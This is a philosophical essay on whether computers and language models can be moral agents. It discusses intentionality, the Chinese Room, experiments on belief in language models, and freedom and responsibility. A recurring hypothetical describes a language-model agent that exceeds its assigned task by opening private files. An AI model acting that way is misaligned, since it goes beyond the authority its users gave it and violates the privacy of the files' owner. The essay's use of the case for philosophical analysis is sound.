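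Johnson has kept the main idea in later work. In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) call it "triadic agency", which combines the causal agency of artefacts with intentional agency. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues object in *Moral agency without responsibility?* that although Johnson refuses to call computers moral agents, her approach still tends to absorb their behaviour into moral agency. They would keep the words "agent" and "agency" for humans and use different terms for the causal contributions of machines. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides hold people responsible and accept that a computer's behaviour matters morally. But the choice of words affects how easily one can describe a case like the landmine. Saying only that the mine caused the death makes the mine sound like a rockslide, which Johnson wanted to avoid.

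### Acting on someone else's behalf

In their joint work, Johnson and Powers looked for a kind of agency that a computer could have without intelligence or consciousness. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2009), they compare computer systems with people who act for others. They note that most discussions of moral agency assume an individual with a first-person point of view, who pursues personal desires and interests within moral limits. Lawyers, stockbrokers and managers of performers also pursue their clients' interests, and have special duties because of their role. A stockbroker who thinks a share will rise may still have to sell it if the client insists.

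Computers resemble these surrogates in that a user, like a client, wants a certain outcome, supplies information and expects the agent to stay within certain limits. A client can sue a human surrogate who falls below the accepted standard of diligence or exceeds the authority the client gave. Johnson and Powers suggest developing similar standards for computer agents, perhaps before putting them into operation. They also ask whether a program can "know" when it is appropriate to give information about its client to a government or a marketing agency.

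The model fits the language-model agent well. Somebody gave the agent a task, and it exceeded its authority when it opened the private files. We can say this without deciding whether the agent has beliefs, just as we can say that a company's product did not meet a safety standard.

The comparison is less helpful about blame. A lawyer who forges a document for a client cannot excuse herself by pointing to her role, because she could have refused. She brings her ordinary moral agency to the role, and the comparison does not show that the program has a similar capacity. Tollon discusses an example from Johnson's later writing in which a traffic light and an officer directing traffic perform the same function but differ morally. An officer who keeps waving his friends through is corrupt, while a light that keeps favouring one road needs repair.

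Readers have disagreed about how much the surrogate model was meant to prove. In their introduction to *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy*, which contains the chapter, the editors van den Hoven and Weckert say the chapter argues that computer systems can be considered moral agents but leaves open whether they can also be responsible. Powers later denied that the chapter claimed computers are genuine moral agents. The editors' reading is understandable, because the stated aim in the chapter's official summary is to "reveal the moral agency of computers". But an entity that must meet professional standards and can never answer for breaking them has at most part of what people usually mean by moral agency.

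In a later chapter for Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), Johnson and Merel Noorman draw the distinction more sharply by separating three senses of "agency". Two of these are making a causal difference and performing tasks on behalf of people, and they think it makes sense to speak of the moral agency of artefacts in both. The third is autonomy, the ability to think, decide and intend, and to act accordingly. They object to arguments that give a machine the moral status that goes with human autonomy because some feature of the machine resembles it. A refrigerator regulates its own temperature and so might seem autonomous, but it does this only as long as a power station supplies it with electricity and somebody pays the bill.

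### Powers's definition

Powers takes the second of Johnson's two options. He accepts the traditional account of action and argues that computers could meet it. For him, a computer's moral agency depends on whether it has intentional states that cause its decisions and actions. He sets aside the common arguments that computers are moral agents because they now do important work or because they increasingly resemble human agents. He does not claim that existing machines have such states, and he says that consciousness is not required.

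He assembles his definition from four accounts of agency, each of which adds something to the one before:

- A causal agent is simply a cause. An earthquake can be a causal agent of a death.
- Aristotle adds deliberation about things that one's own efforts can change.
- Kant adds practical reason, which can overrule a person's inclinations.
- Davidson adds that an agent has intentional states, which cause the action and which the agent can cite to explain it.

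Powers then defines a moral patient as a being to whom harm is morally relevant under some moral theory. A is a moral agent if and only if A acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient.

To show how this works for a human being, Powers describes a man called Smith who kills a man called Jones. Smith wants to kill Jones, has beliefs about where the weapon is and how hard he must strike, and intends to bring it down on Jones's head as he swings. In a second version, Smith has no wish to kill Jones, but trips and fatally hits him with a blunt object he is carrying. The explanation of Jones's death then no longer includes any reason Smith had for killing him. Powers thinks this would probably defeat the claim that Smith acted as a moral agent. He says "probably" because Smith may have been grossly negligent in how he carried the object.

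Powers then replaces Smith with a computer that contains three representations: that Jones is at certain coordinates, that Jones is to be killed, and a command to use lethal force against him. These states cause the machine to kill Jones in the normal operation of its software. Powers says that we would be tempted to attribute moral agency to the computer as a whole. In a second version, an electrical surge switches a series of gates that the software does not control, and the machine kills Jones in the same way. We would then attribute no agency to the computer, just as we attribute none to Smith when he trips. Powers adds that the computer's intelligence is not at issue, only whether its intentional states caused the harm.

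The two deaths look the same from outside but have different causes, and that difference is important. But the example can persuade only readers who already accept that the three representations are the computer's own intentional states, which Powers asks them to grant "for the moment" and defends afterwards. A guided missile also stores the coordinates of its target and a command to strike. Johnson would say that the machine was poised to kill whomever its designers or users selected, and that Jones died because of what they and the machine did together. If the only reason for killing Jones was an officer's, the machine carried out that reason and had none of its own.

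Powers also argues from the assumption that whatever made humans into moral agents is entirely physical. Since we are "all machine", he says, there is no ability that a computer must lack in principle. But digestion is entirely physical too, and a computer cannot digest food by running the right program. Powers's assumption rules out the objection that a machine lacks an immaterial soul, but it does not show that a computer's kind of physical organisation can produce reasons.

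Powers's phrase "normal operation" raises a further difficulty. He says that the killing must not result from a bug. But whether something is a bug depends on what the programmers wanted, and on his own view a machine's agency should depend on the machine's states. Suppose a programming mistake puts Jones's name on the kill list, and the machine then kills him as its software directs. The programmers would call this a malfunction. Yet the same three representations caused the death in the same way as before, so if the machine acted in the original case, it acted here too, just as a person who kills the wrong man because of a clerical error still kills him intentionally.

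The language-model agent's developers would probably call its opening of the private files a failure. On Powers's account, the agent still acted if its own states amounted to reasons and caused it to open the files.

### Small children and cats

By Powers's definition, the three-year-old is a moral agent. She hits her brother to get her toy back. That reason is her own and causes the blow, and her brother is a moral patient. Yet Powers says in the same article that it would be "very strange" to call small children moral agents. He supposes that they have intentional states, but explains that they lack the rational capability for full agency.

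Cats raise the same problem. A cat that waits by a hole in the wall apparently wants a mouse and believes that one is inside. When it kills the mouse, it harms a creature that can suffer, and on many ethical theories the mouse is a moral patient. Powers could deny that cats have reasons, but this would be hard to reconcile with his argument about machines. He supports an inclusive view of their intentional states by appealing to Colin Allen's argument for a similarly inclusive view of animals.

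These results arise because the definition takes an account of action and adds only that the action affects a patient. Suppose the three-year-old hits a cushion and then hits her brother, for the same reason and with the same understanding of what she is doing. The second blow matters more because it hurts someone, but it does not make her a different kind of agent. Whether someone is a moral agent must depend on what they are capable of, not on whether their action affects a patient.

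Johnson's five conditions have the same gap. The three-year-old has beliefs, desires and, it seems, an intending to act. She moves her arm because of them, and the blow hurts her brother. Johnson could answer that a three-year-old is not yet free in the relevant sense. But if freedom is whatever explains why John shoots and Jack does not, then young children have it too, since two of them can want the same toy and only one decide to hit. Johnson offers her conditions as a test of whether behaviour is an action open to moral evaluation, and they do not by themselves determine who can be held responsible for that action.

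The conditions also exclude some clear wrongs. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses has done something terrible even if nobody is hurt or notices, but Johnson's fifth condition requires an effect on a patient. Her second condition requires an outward event, which is hard to find when a lifeguard decides to let an enemy drown, since he may not move at all. Powers's phrase "to cause harm or benefit" could describe either what the agent aims at or what actually happens. The first reading covers the man who misses but not a driver who hurts someone while racing to win a bet, and the second covers the driver but not the man who misses.

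Powers's own article suggests a better definition. He begins by saying that future computers will act on moral reasons and will recognise other beings as patients whom they should protect and perhaps respect. If we added this ability to the definition, a moral agent would be an agent that can recognise that others matter morally and can take this as a reason in deciding how to treat them. The definition would require only the ability, not its exercise, since Smith presumably knows that Jones's life matters and kills him anyway. The cat would no longer qualify, and the three-year-old would qualify only to the extent that she has begun to understand why she should not hit her brother.

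But the machine that killed Jones would no longer qualify either. It represents where Jones is and that he is to be killed, and nothing in Powers's description suggests that it could have treated the value of Jones's life as a reason to spare him.

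## Whether a machine's beliefs and intentions can be its own

Powers's machine has a state that represents where Jones is. A pin in a map can also represent where Jones is, but nobody thinks the map believes anything. If its states are like the pin, the machine had no reason for killing Jones, even though those states caused his death.

### Original and derived intentionality

A pin that marks Jones's position is about Jones because someone put it there for that purpose. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A state has original (or "intrinsic") intentionality if it is about something whether or not anyone interprets it that way.

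Keshet contrasts a thermometer with a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people built the thermometer to show temperatures and read it that way. If the room is really at 18°C, the thermometer is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because it never believed the room was at 22°C. The person's thought means something to her, so she can be surprised to find no dog there.

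A goal can be someone's own because they hold it or because it originated with them, and people arguing about machines often confuse the two. A soldier who kills Jones on an officer's orders did not originate the goal, but he understands the order and forms his own intention to carry it out. Moral agency cannot require goals that nobody else supplied, since people get many of theirs from parents and employers, but it may well require that a goal mean something to whoever acts on it.

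### The Chinese Room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes the best-known argument that a program cannot produce original intentionality. He was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In a story of this kind, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader can infer that he did not eat it, and Schank's program could draw similar conclusions. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

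Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out when he receives certain others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. Set out in steps, the argument is:

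1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle extends this conclusion to every program and every kind of intentionality. Programs manipulate symbols by their form, so they have "only a syntax but no semantics", and any meaning the symbols have is in the minds of the programmers and users. He also takes it to be an empirical fact that causal features of the brain produce human intentionality. It follows that a machine with intentionality would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that writing a program could not by itself give it those powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that his wider target is functionalism as a theory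 of what mental states are.

According to the systems reply, the first step is false. Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese.

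Searle's answer to the systems reply is inconclusive. Most of what goes on in a person's brain is opaque to that person, so a process Searle carries out could amount to understanding Chinese even if he doesn't understand it himself. But the only evidence the systems reply offers that the system understands Chinese is that it gives good answers, and Searle is right that this begs the question against him. He also objects that the reply would imply that his stomach is a mind, since we can describe digestion as information processing. That comparison is strained, because a stomach does not produce sensible answers to questions.

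In the robot reply, the computer is put in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are causally connected to the things they are about. Searle answers that some of the symbols he receives might come from a camera, and some of those he hands out might move the robot's legs, but he would not know this and would still be matching shapes. This shows that the connections would mean nothing to the man in the room, but the reply was about the robot. If a symbol means "dog" because dogs regularly cause it and it leads to behaviour suited to dogs, the man's ignorance matters no more than a nerve cell's ignorance of what it signals.

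The Chinese Room gives a good reason not to credit a program with understanding merely because its answers are right. It does not show that no computer has original intentionality, and Searle does not claim this. He holds that brains are machines, and that whether something made of other materials could have intentionality is an empirical question. He doesn't identify which features of the brain matter, so we cannot use his theory to determine whether a particular machine has them.

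### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that original intentionality does not exist, so machines do not lack it. He began with how we predict what things will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or by working through its program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and so expect a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

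On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behaviour, and there is no further question whether it really has them. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains, how well treating a system this way works is an objective fact, and the patterns of behaviour that we call beliefs are also objective.

Dennett argues against the distinction using the example of a device in an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when it detects a quarter. Its owner ships it to Panama, where the new owner uses it to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same weight, size and metal. Nothing inside the device has changed, but its state now signals a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter would set it off by mistake. Most philosophers accept that what the state means depends on how people use the device. Dennett thinks that what a human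 thought means similarly depends on the best interpretation of the thinker's behaviour, needs and surroundings, and that where two interpretations are equally good, no deeper fact decides between them.

He also imagines someone who wants to be alive in the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until then. For four centuries the robot must find energy, avoid danger, bargain with other robots and set itself goals that its builder never foresaw. If a designed thing's thoughts have only derived intentionality, so do the robot's. But evolution, in effect, designed human beings to preserve genes. By the same reasoning, our own thoughts would derive their meaning from genes, which have no thoughts.

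Defenders of original intentionality can reply that genes are the wrong kind of thing to derive meaning from. A pin that stands for Jones gets its meaning from someone's thought about Jones, but evolution had no thoughts. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) lists four claims that Dennett appears to make and argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. Two of the claims are that humans have only derived intentionality and that original and derived intentionality are not distinct. These two are in tension, because the first relies on the distinction that the second denies.

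The robot example nevertheless shows that a thing's intentionality is not derived merely because the thing has a maker. If a process with no intentions could produce creatures whose thoughts are their own, it is not obvious why a training process could not. The example is a weaker reason to abandon the distinction between original and derived intentionality, since the person who thinks a dog is in the yard still seems different from the thermometer.

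### What could show that a computer's states mean nothing to it?

Powers rejects Dennett's approach and wants computers to have reasons in the full sense. He separates external intentional states from internal ones. External states include sentences, maps and the design of artefacts, such as a shovel handle that reflects its designer's knowledge of the size of a human hand. Internal states, such as beliefs and desires, mean something to whoever has them. Powers thinks a computer obviously has external states, as when it displays a warning, and argues that some computers could have internal ones too.

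He expects critics to object that nobody will find a belief among a computer's circuits. In reply, he imagines neuroscientists who scan a man's brain to explain his strange behaviour. Even if they explain it completely, they will not have shown him his reasons, because reasons belong to a different kind of explanation, which refers to beliefs, desires and plans. This is a good reply, because if we cannot point to a person's reasons on a brain scan, we should not expect to find a machine's reasons by inspecting its hardware.

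Powers says he can think of no evidence that could show a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it. He adds that we cannot observe other people's internal states either, and have to rely on what they say and do.

The lack of disproof does not support Powers's view. Nobody can prove that the states of a thermostat or a map mean nothing to it, so the argument would be just as good a reason for crediting the map with beliefs. We have positive evidence that other people have mental states. Searle points out that we attribute mental states to dogs and apes because we cannot otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to us. A computer is made of different stuff, and its program may explain its behaviour. Neither point proves that it has no beliefs, but both are relevant evidence, which Powers said he could not think of.

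Powers also argues that intentional states do not require consciousness, since a book contains them and is not conscious. But a book has only external states, so the example doesn't show whether a belief could mean something to a being that is not conscious.

John Haugeland, whom Powers quotes, makes the more useful suggestion that nothing has original intentionality unless it can think about itself and its own thoughts, or the thoughts of others, or the difference between truth and error, or norms and values. The thermometer cannot treat its reading as wrong, but a machine that kept track of its own errors would at least have begun to meet this condition.

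### Whether a designed machine can form intentions

Even a machine whose states meant something to it might be acting only on its designer's behalf. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, examines the idea that a machine's agency is always derived from its designer's, much as the meaning of a map is derived from its maker's. He discusses an argument that Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
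2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines cannot have such a perspective.
4. Therefore, machines cannot be agents.

A first-person perspective is the ability to think of oneself *as* oneself. Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is demanding his own capture, so "I" does more than pick out a person by description. Baker followed Héctor-Neri Castañeda's account, on which to intend something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought. She argued that a computer has only information about itself from the outside, and that no amount of such information is enough for a thing to think of itself as "I".

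Berkich thinks this is too much to require even of people. A caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" and endorse the thought before climbing. On Davidson's theory, he only has to want to escape, believe that climbing will let him, and climb because of that desire and belief. His belief has to concern himself, but he need not think of himself as "I". A robot could meet this condition by representing its own position on a map. Baker later accepted that a dog can reason from its own point of view without having any concept of itself, as when it wants its bone and digs where it buried it.

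Berkich also rejects her picture of programming. It would fit a toy car that follows routes set by notched plastic disks, since whoever cut the notches determined everything the car does. But machines can use sensors to gather information that no programmer had, learn by trial and error, and run programs that other programs wrote. His example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but the rovers mapped the terrain, compared routes by their obstacles and slopes, and chose one. He calls this forming intentions "of the crudest sort", and concedes that showing that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all would take further argument.

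The rovers are good evidence against the idea that designers' intentions explain everything a machine does, since nobody on Earth decided which side of a given rock they would pass. But a thermometer's maker did not decide that it would read 22°C today either, so getting information from the world is not enough to make a state a machine's own. Unlike the thermometer, the rover uses its map to choose a route and can revise the map. If the rover has no point of view, though, a wrong turn is a mistake only from mission control's.

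The language-model agent's decision to open the private files resembles the rover's choice of route. Its developers' intentions do not explain that decision, but this alone does not show that the agent had an intention.

### Keshet's argument about language models

Keshet argues that language models have neither intentions nor anything else that could make them responsible:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
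2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Being an agent of this kind is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Transformer-based systems, the kind to which most language models belong, have no intrinsic intentionality and cannot regard their actions as their own, so they do not have free will in this sense.
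5. Therefore, they are not the kind of thing that can be morally responsible.

Bearing a commitment means taking an action as one's own and understanding what would count as fulfilling it. Someone who promises to help a friend move house knows what she has promised, can tell whether she has kept the promise, and can admit or disown what she did. Most people would accept that we expect something close to this of a responsible person. Keshet and his opponents are most likely to disagree about the fourth premise, which he supports in several ways.

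A transformer language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and the program picks one, often partly at random. Keshet is right that a random pick is not a choice, but this does not bear on the computation that made some tokens far more probable than others. If we removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token, we would still have to ask whether that computation involved anything like a belief or a reason.

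Keshet also argues that a model learns to predict the next token in human-written text, and that nothing in this objective represents truth or meaning. He says that developers do not use sampling in training, but they do in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores of answers it generates. In any case, the training objective alone doesn't tell us what a system learned in order to meet it. For example, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and it produced people who care whether theorems are true.

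His third line of support comes from Searle and from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols could mean anything to a system that connects them only with other symbols. Keshet cites evidence that text still dominates the output of models that also process images or sound. This may show that these models are poorly grounded in the world, but not that they have no grounding. He supports the claim that models lack a first-person perspective by saying there is "no evidence" of one. Powers drew the opposite conclusion from a similar lack of evidence, and neither inference is safe.

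Keshet replies to four objections.

- **The intentional stance.** Some may say that it is enough that we can usefully treat a model as having beliefs. Keshet replies that this helps us predict the model but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to it. Dennett would deny that there is any such further fact, so the reply restates the disagreement.
- **Functionalism.** A functionalist may say that a model has mental states if it has the right causal organisation. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists are concerned with the organisation between input and output, so the reply misses them.
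- **Compatibilism.** Many philosophers think that a free action can have causes, provided that the agent responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this for the sake of argument and says that models respond to statistical correlations instead. A system might do both, however, if the correlations it has learned include those between reasons and what they support.
- **Moral reasoning.** Models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, and treat neither statement as binding.

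The last reply is the strongest. People contradict themselves too, but we can remind them of what they said last week and expect them to withdraw one of the statements. A model that carries nothing over from one conversation to the next cannot be held to its statements from last week. However, this limit comes from a lack of memory, which developers can add, rather than from the transformer architecture. It is also less of a problem for a language-model agent during a long task, where an earlier plan remains available and can constrain what the agent does later.

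### Do a model's words mean anything?

Keshet overlooks where the tokens came from when claiming that a model deals only in relations between them. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a sign's meaning depends on its function, which is the effect of earlier instances that explains why people or animals kept reproducing it. Bees still dance because earlier dances led other bees to nectar, and a dance is about the place where nectar should be, even if the bee is wrong. Similarly, people keep using "dog" because enough earlier uses directed attention to dogs.

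A language model produces "dog" because its training text contained human uses of the word. On Millikan's theory, the model's word therefore belongs to the same family as ours and is about dogs. The model would not need to have seen a dog, just as a person blind from birth can talk about colours.

This is a good reason to think that a model's sentences have meaning, but it does not show that the model means anything by them. The warning printed on a medicine bottle is about the medicine, but the machine that printed it has not warned anybody. To tell whether a model means what its sentences say, we need to know whether its internal states play the role that beliefs play in a speaker.

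### Experiments on belief in language models

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, investigated this in two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. They gave each model questions with two competing answers. For example, a prompt might cite the Encyclopedia Britannica as saying that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, then ask who manufactured it. The model had previously answered such questions correctly, so the prompt's answer, Fiat, conflicted with the one it had learned, Nissan. A second task used ambiguous pronouns, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", where "it" could grammatically refer to either noun.

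The researchers define a belief as a representation that arises inside the model in response to the input, and they understand beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour. They treat the model's final answer as its action. To measure a belief's strength, they took the list of numbers that represents a token at some stage of processing and inserted it into a separate run of the model, in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Nissan, for example, they counted the list as encoding Nissan. They repeated this throughout the model's written reasoning. An answer's "dominance" is the proportion of lists that encoded it, and they subtracted the false answer's dominance from the true one's to see which was more dominant.

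On the factual questions alone, the median difference favoured the true answer by 0.45 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama. When the prompt asserted the false answer, the difference fell to 0.21 for Llama and −0.35 for Gemma, so Gemma's median now favoured the false answer. Mentioning the false answer in an unrelated statement had a much smaller effect. Gemma's median difference was −0.40 when the prompt attributed the claim to a reliable source and −0.22 when it attributed the claim to an unreliable one, such as an anonymous Reddit post.

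To test whether these representations influence the answer, the researchers strengthened the representation of the unchosen answer while the model was reasoning. They counted any shift in the two answers' relative scores in the intended direction as a success, even if the model's answer stayed the same. Such a shift would happen half the time by chance.

The researchers also tested whether the models could monitor their own states. Each model saw 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been inside the model. It then had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

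| Task and model | Strengthening the false or implausible answer succeeded | Strengthening the true or plausible answer succeeded | Correct labels for the model's own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, Gemma | 85.4% | 66.7% | 42–48% |
| Factual questions, Llama | 75.5% | 83.3% | 46–54% |
| Pronouns, Gemma | 67.3% | 73.5% | 39–43% |
| Pronouns, Llama | 82.6% | 71.4% | 34–35% |

A model might label questions well just by noticing patterns in their wording. The researchers therefore inserted a representation of the false answer and left the text unchanged. On the factual questions, Gemma then labelled the false answer's dominance "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%. The same intervention had no effect on Llama in the pronoun task.

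These results count against Keshet's description of models as having nothing but statistical patterns in text. The models have internal states that respond to how reliable a source appears and affect their answers. The monitoring results also make it harder to claim that a model's computation involves no reference to itself, though the models were usually wrong about their own states.

It is less clear that the states are beliefs. The method detects whether a representation encodes Nissan, and someone can have Nissan in mind while denying that Nissan made the car. The researchers average over all of the reasoning partly to reduce this problem. Another problem is that the false answer became most dominant when they told Gemma to treat the user's input as absolutely authoritative. A person who agreed to play along would also give the false answer without believing it. Dominance may therefore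 measure which answer the model is preparing to give rather than the one it believes.

The experiments also cannot show that the states have original intentionality. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature and turns on the heater, and bending it by hand can turn on the heater too. An experiment of this kind shows that a state affects what a system does, not that the state means anything to the system. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues make no claim about subjective experience and describe their findings as functional information processing. They also studied single answers, so their results do not show whether a language-model agent can form an intention and keep to it through a long task.

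### Commitment as a position among others

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no experiment on a model's internal states could show that it makes commitments. He draws on Robert Brandom's view that to commit oneself is to take up a position in a shared practice, where others can challenge what one has said, demand reasons for it and impose sanctions, and where one bears the consequences if those reasons turn out to be bad. A model might report its own states perfectly without having such a position. Researchers have planted concepts in a model's processing and found that the model can sometimes report them. Fenoglio argues that these experiments show causal connections between states and reports, not commitments.

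This argument is more convincing than one from how transformers work, but it creates a problem for Keshet. If a commitment is a position in a practice, a system's architecture cannot rule out its having commitments, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give an artificial system such a position. A corporation seems to have one already. It signs contracts, and courts can make it pay for breaking them, though its records mean something only because people write and read them. So either commitment does not require intrinsic intentionality, or the corporation's commitments are really those of its members.

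Fenoglio's account has the opposite weakness. We could give a program a bank account, require it to pay damages and let other people challenge its statements, and it might still not understand what it had promised. The kind of commitment that makes someone blameworthy seems to require both this standing and some grasp of what it involves. The three-year-old has begun to acquire both, since she can say she is sorry and her parents can ask whether she means it. The language-model agent can also produce an apology, but at present the person whose files it opened would complain to the company that runs it.

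## Whether a designed system can choose freely

Someone who breaks a promise at gunpoint may fully understand the promise but has no real choice about keeping it. A machine might likewise understand its commitments but lack the freedom to keep or break them. Johnson thinks all computers lack this freedom. For her, freedom explains why John shoots Mary while Jack, who has the same beliefs and desires, does not. She contrasts people with animals and machines as Descartes saw them, which behave from necessity, so we can explain their behavior by causes but not by reasons.

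### Unpredictability and chance

Johnson considers the reply that some computers do not behave from necessity. Neural networks learn to do things that their programmers neither foresaw nor understand, which might seem to give them something like the openness of human choice. She answers that a network could be "free" in some sense without being free as people are, and she doubts we could ever tell whether the two kinds of freedom are alike, because people and computers are embodied differently.

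A system's output can be unpredictable and still be completely determined, so unpredictability does not show that the system chooses freely. Few people know what 7,919 times 6,841 is, but a calculator will give the same answer every time. Running a trained neural network is a much longer calculation, but the same input should still give the same output, apart from any random numbers that programmers add. The output can surprise us because we could not do the calculation ourselves.

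Adding real chance would not make the network free either. Suppose John's decision was undetermined, so that if we replayed the moment before he reached for the gun, with everything about him the same, he would sometimes shoot and sometimes not. Nothing in his character or thinking would explain why he shot this time, and the shooting would look more like bad luck than a choice. A robot that fired whenever a radioactive atom decayed would have less control over its gun than one that fired according to a plan.

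Chance therefore doesn't support the claim that an unpredictable machine is free, or help Johnson's argument, which requires John's undetermined intention to belong to John in a way that a random event does not. Some philosophers reply that an undetermined choice can be the agent's own if the agent had reasons for each option and would have acted on reasons either way. But a machine would also meet this condition if it had reasons for two options and a random event determined which one it chose.

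### Freedom as responsiveness to reasons

Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists think nobody would be free or responsible if determinism were true, while compatibilists think people could still be both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some compatibilists deny that responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise.

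In 1969, Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known argument that a person can be morally responsible for an act without having been able to do otherwise. In a version of his example, John has decided to shoot someone, and a neuroscientist has secretly put a device in his brain that will make him shoot if he begins to waver. He never wavers, and the device does nothing. John could not have done otherwise, but he shot for his own reasons, so the device does not seem to excuse him.

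John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that responsibility requires "guidance control". An agent has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, responds to reasons and is the agent's own. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* explains that guidance control is compatible with determinism.

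The agent must be moderately responsive to reasons, which requires two abilities of different strength. The agent must be regularly receptive to reasons, meaning that it recognises them in a pattern other people can understand. If a shop assistant thought that a £100 fine would be a reason not to steal from the till but a £200 fine would not, we would doubt that she understood reasons at all. The agent need only be weakly reactive to reasons, meaning that in at least one possible situation the mechanism would lead it to act differently because of a good reason to do so. An assistant who steals meets this requirement if she would leave the money alone if a police officer were at the counter, but someone with a compulsion so strong that he would steal even then does not. Fischer and Ravizza keep this requirement weak because people are often to blame for ignoring reasons that they recognise.

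For the mechanism to be her own, the assistant must have taken responsibility for it. People normally do this while growing up, as they come to see that their choices affect the world and accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for how they choose. This view of themselves must rest on appropriate evidence.

This account does not require an uncaused choice, so a computer could in principle meet it. A thermostat does not meet it, since it would turn on the heating in a burning house. To find out whether the language-model agent responds to reasons, we could run it again from the same starting point with one consideration changed, such as a note from the files' owner asking others to keep out. We cannot do this with John. If the agent then left the files alone, this would be some evidence of responsiveness, though it might be reacting to the wording of the note rather than the owner's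 objection. The ownership condition is harder for it to meet, because an agent that writes "I take responsibility" may not have come to see itself in any particular way.

### Values that someone else installed

A machine might respond to reasons very well and still get all its values from its makers. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that getting its values this way would prevent the machine from being responsible, even if it had every capacity that moral agency usually requires. They develop the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) by comparing a robot with a person whose values someone else has manipulated.

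Alfred Mele thinks autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have their values. In one of his cases, Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life, until the dean has scientists secretly rewire her to have values just like Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is glad to do so. Many people think Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, though their present psychology is the same.

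Another of Mele's cases is a closer parallel to a designed machine, which, unlike Beth, usually has no earlier values for its makers to replace. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, so she can work out which zygote would grow into a person who brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, a reflective and self-controlled man who, thirty years later, weighs his options, judges one action best, and performs it, bringing about the event Diana planned.

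Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ernie is not responsible for what he does, because Diana designed him to do it.
2. A machine's makers stand to it as Diana stands to Ernie.
3. Therefore, a machine is not responsible for what it does.

Compatibilists disagree about the first premise. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, whose zygote came about in the ordinary way but who is otherwise exactly like Ernie. If determinism is true, causes that existed before Bernie's birth fixed his actions too. Anyone who excuses Ernie must therefore either excuse Bernie as well, as incompatibilists do, or explain why Diana makes a difference.

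Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson think that having a designer makes no difference to whether an agent is responsible. On their non-historical view, responsibility depends on what the agent is like now. For Frankfurt, a person is responsible for an action if he identifies with the motives behind it, wherever they came from. Watson finds it hard to see why a designer's purposes should threaten freedom if blind natural causes do not. On this view, two characters from Alfred Mele's thought experiments are both responsible: Ernie, whom a goddess created so that he would later perform a certain act, and Beth, who was brainwashed into having new values.

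Historical views add a condition about the past. Fischer's version excuses Beth, because the mechanism behind her new conduct is not her own, but it does not excuse Ernie, whose mechanism nobody replaced. This distinction seems sensible. Beth's new values are foreign to her by the measure of her old ones, and we can imagine how she would have objected. Ernie has no values that predate Diana's design, so it is hard to say who he would have been if she had left him alone.

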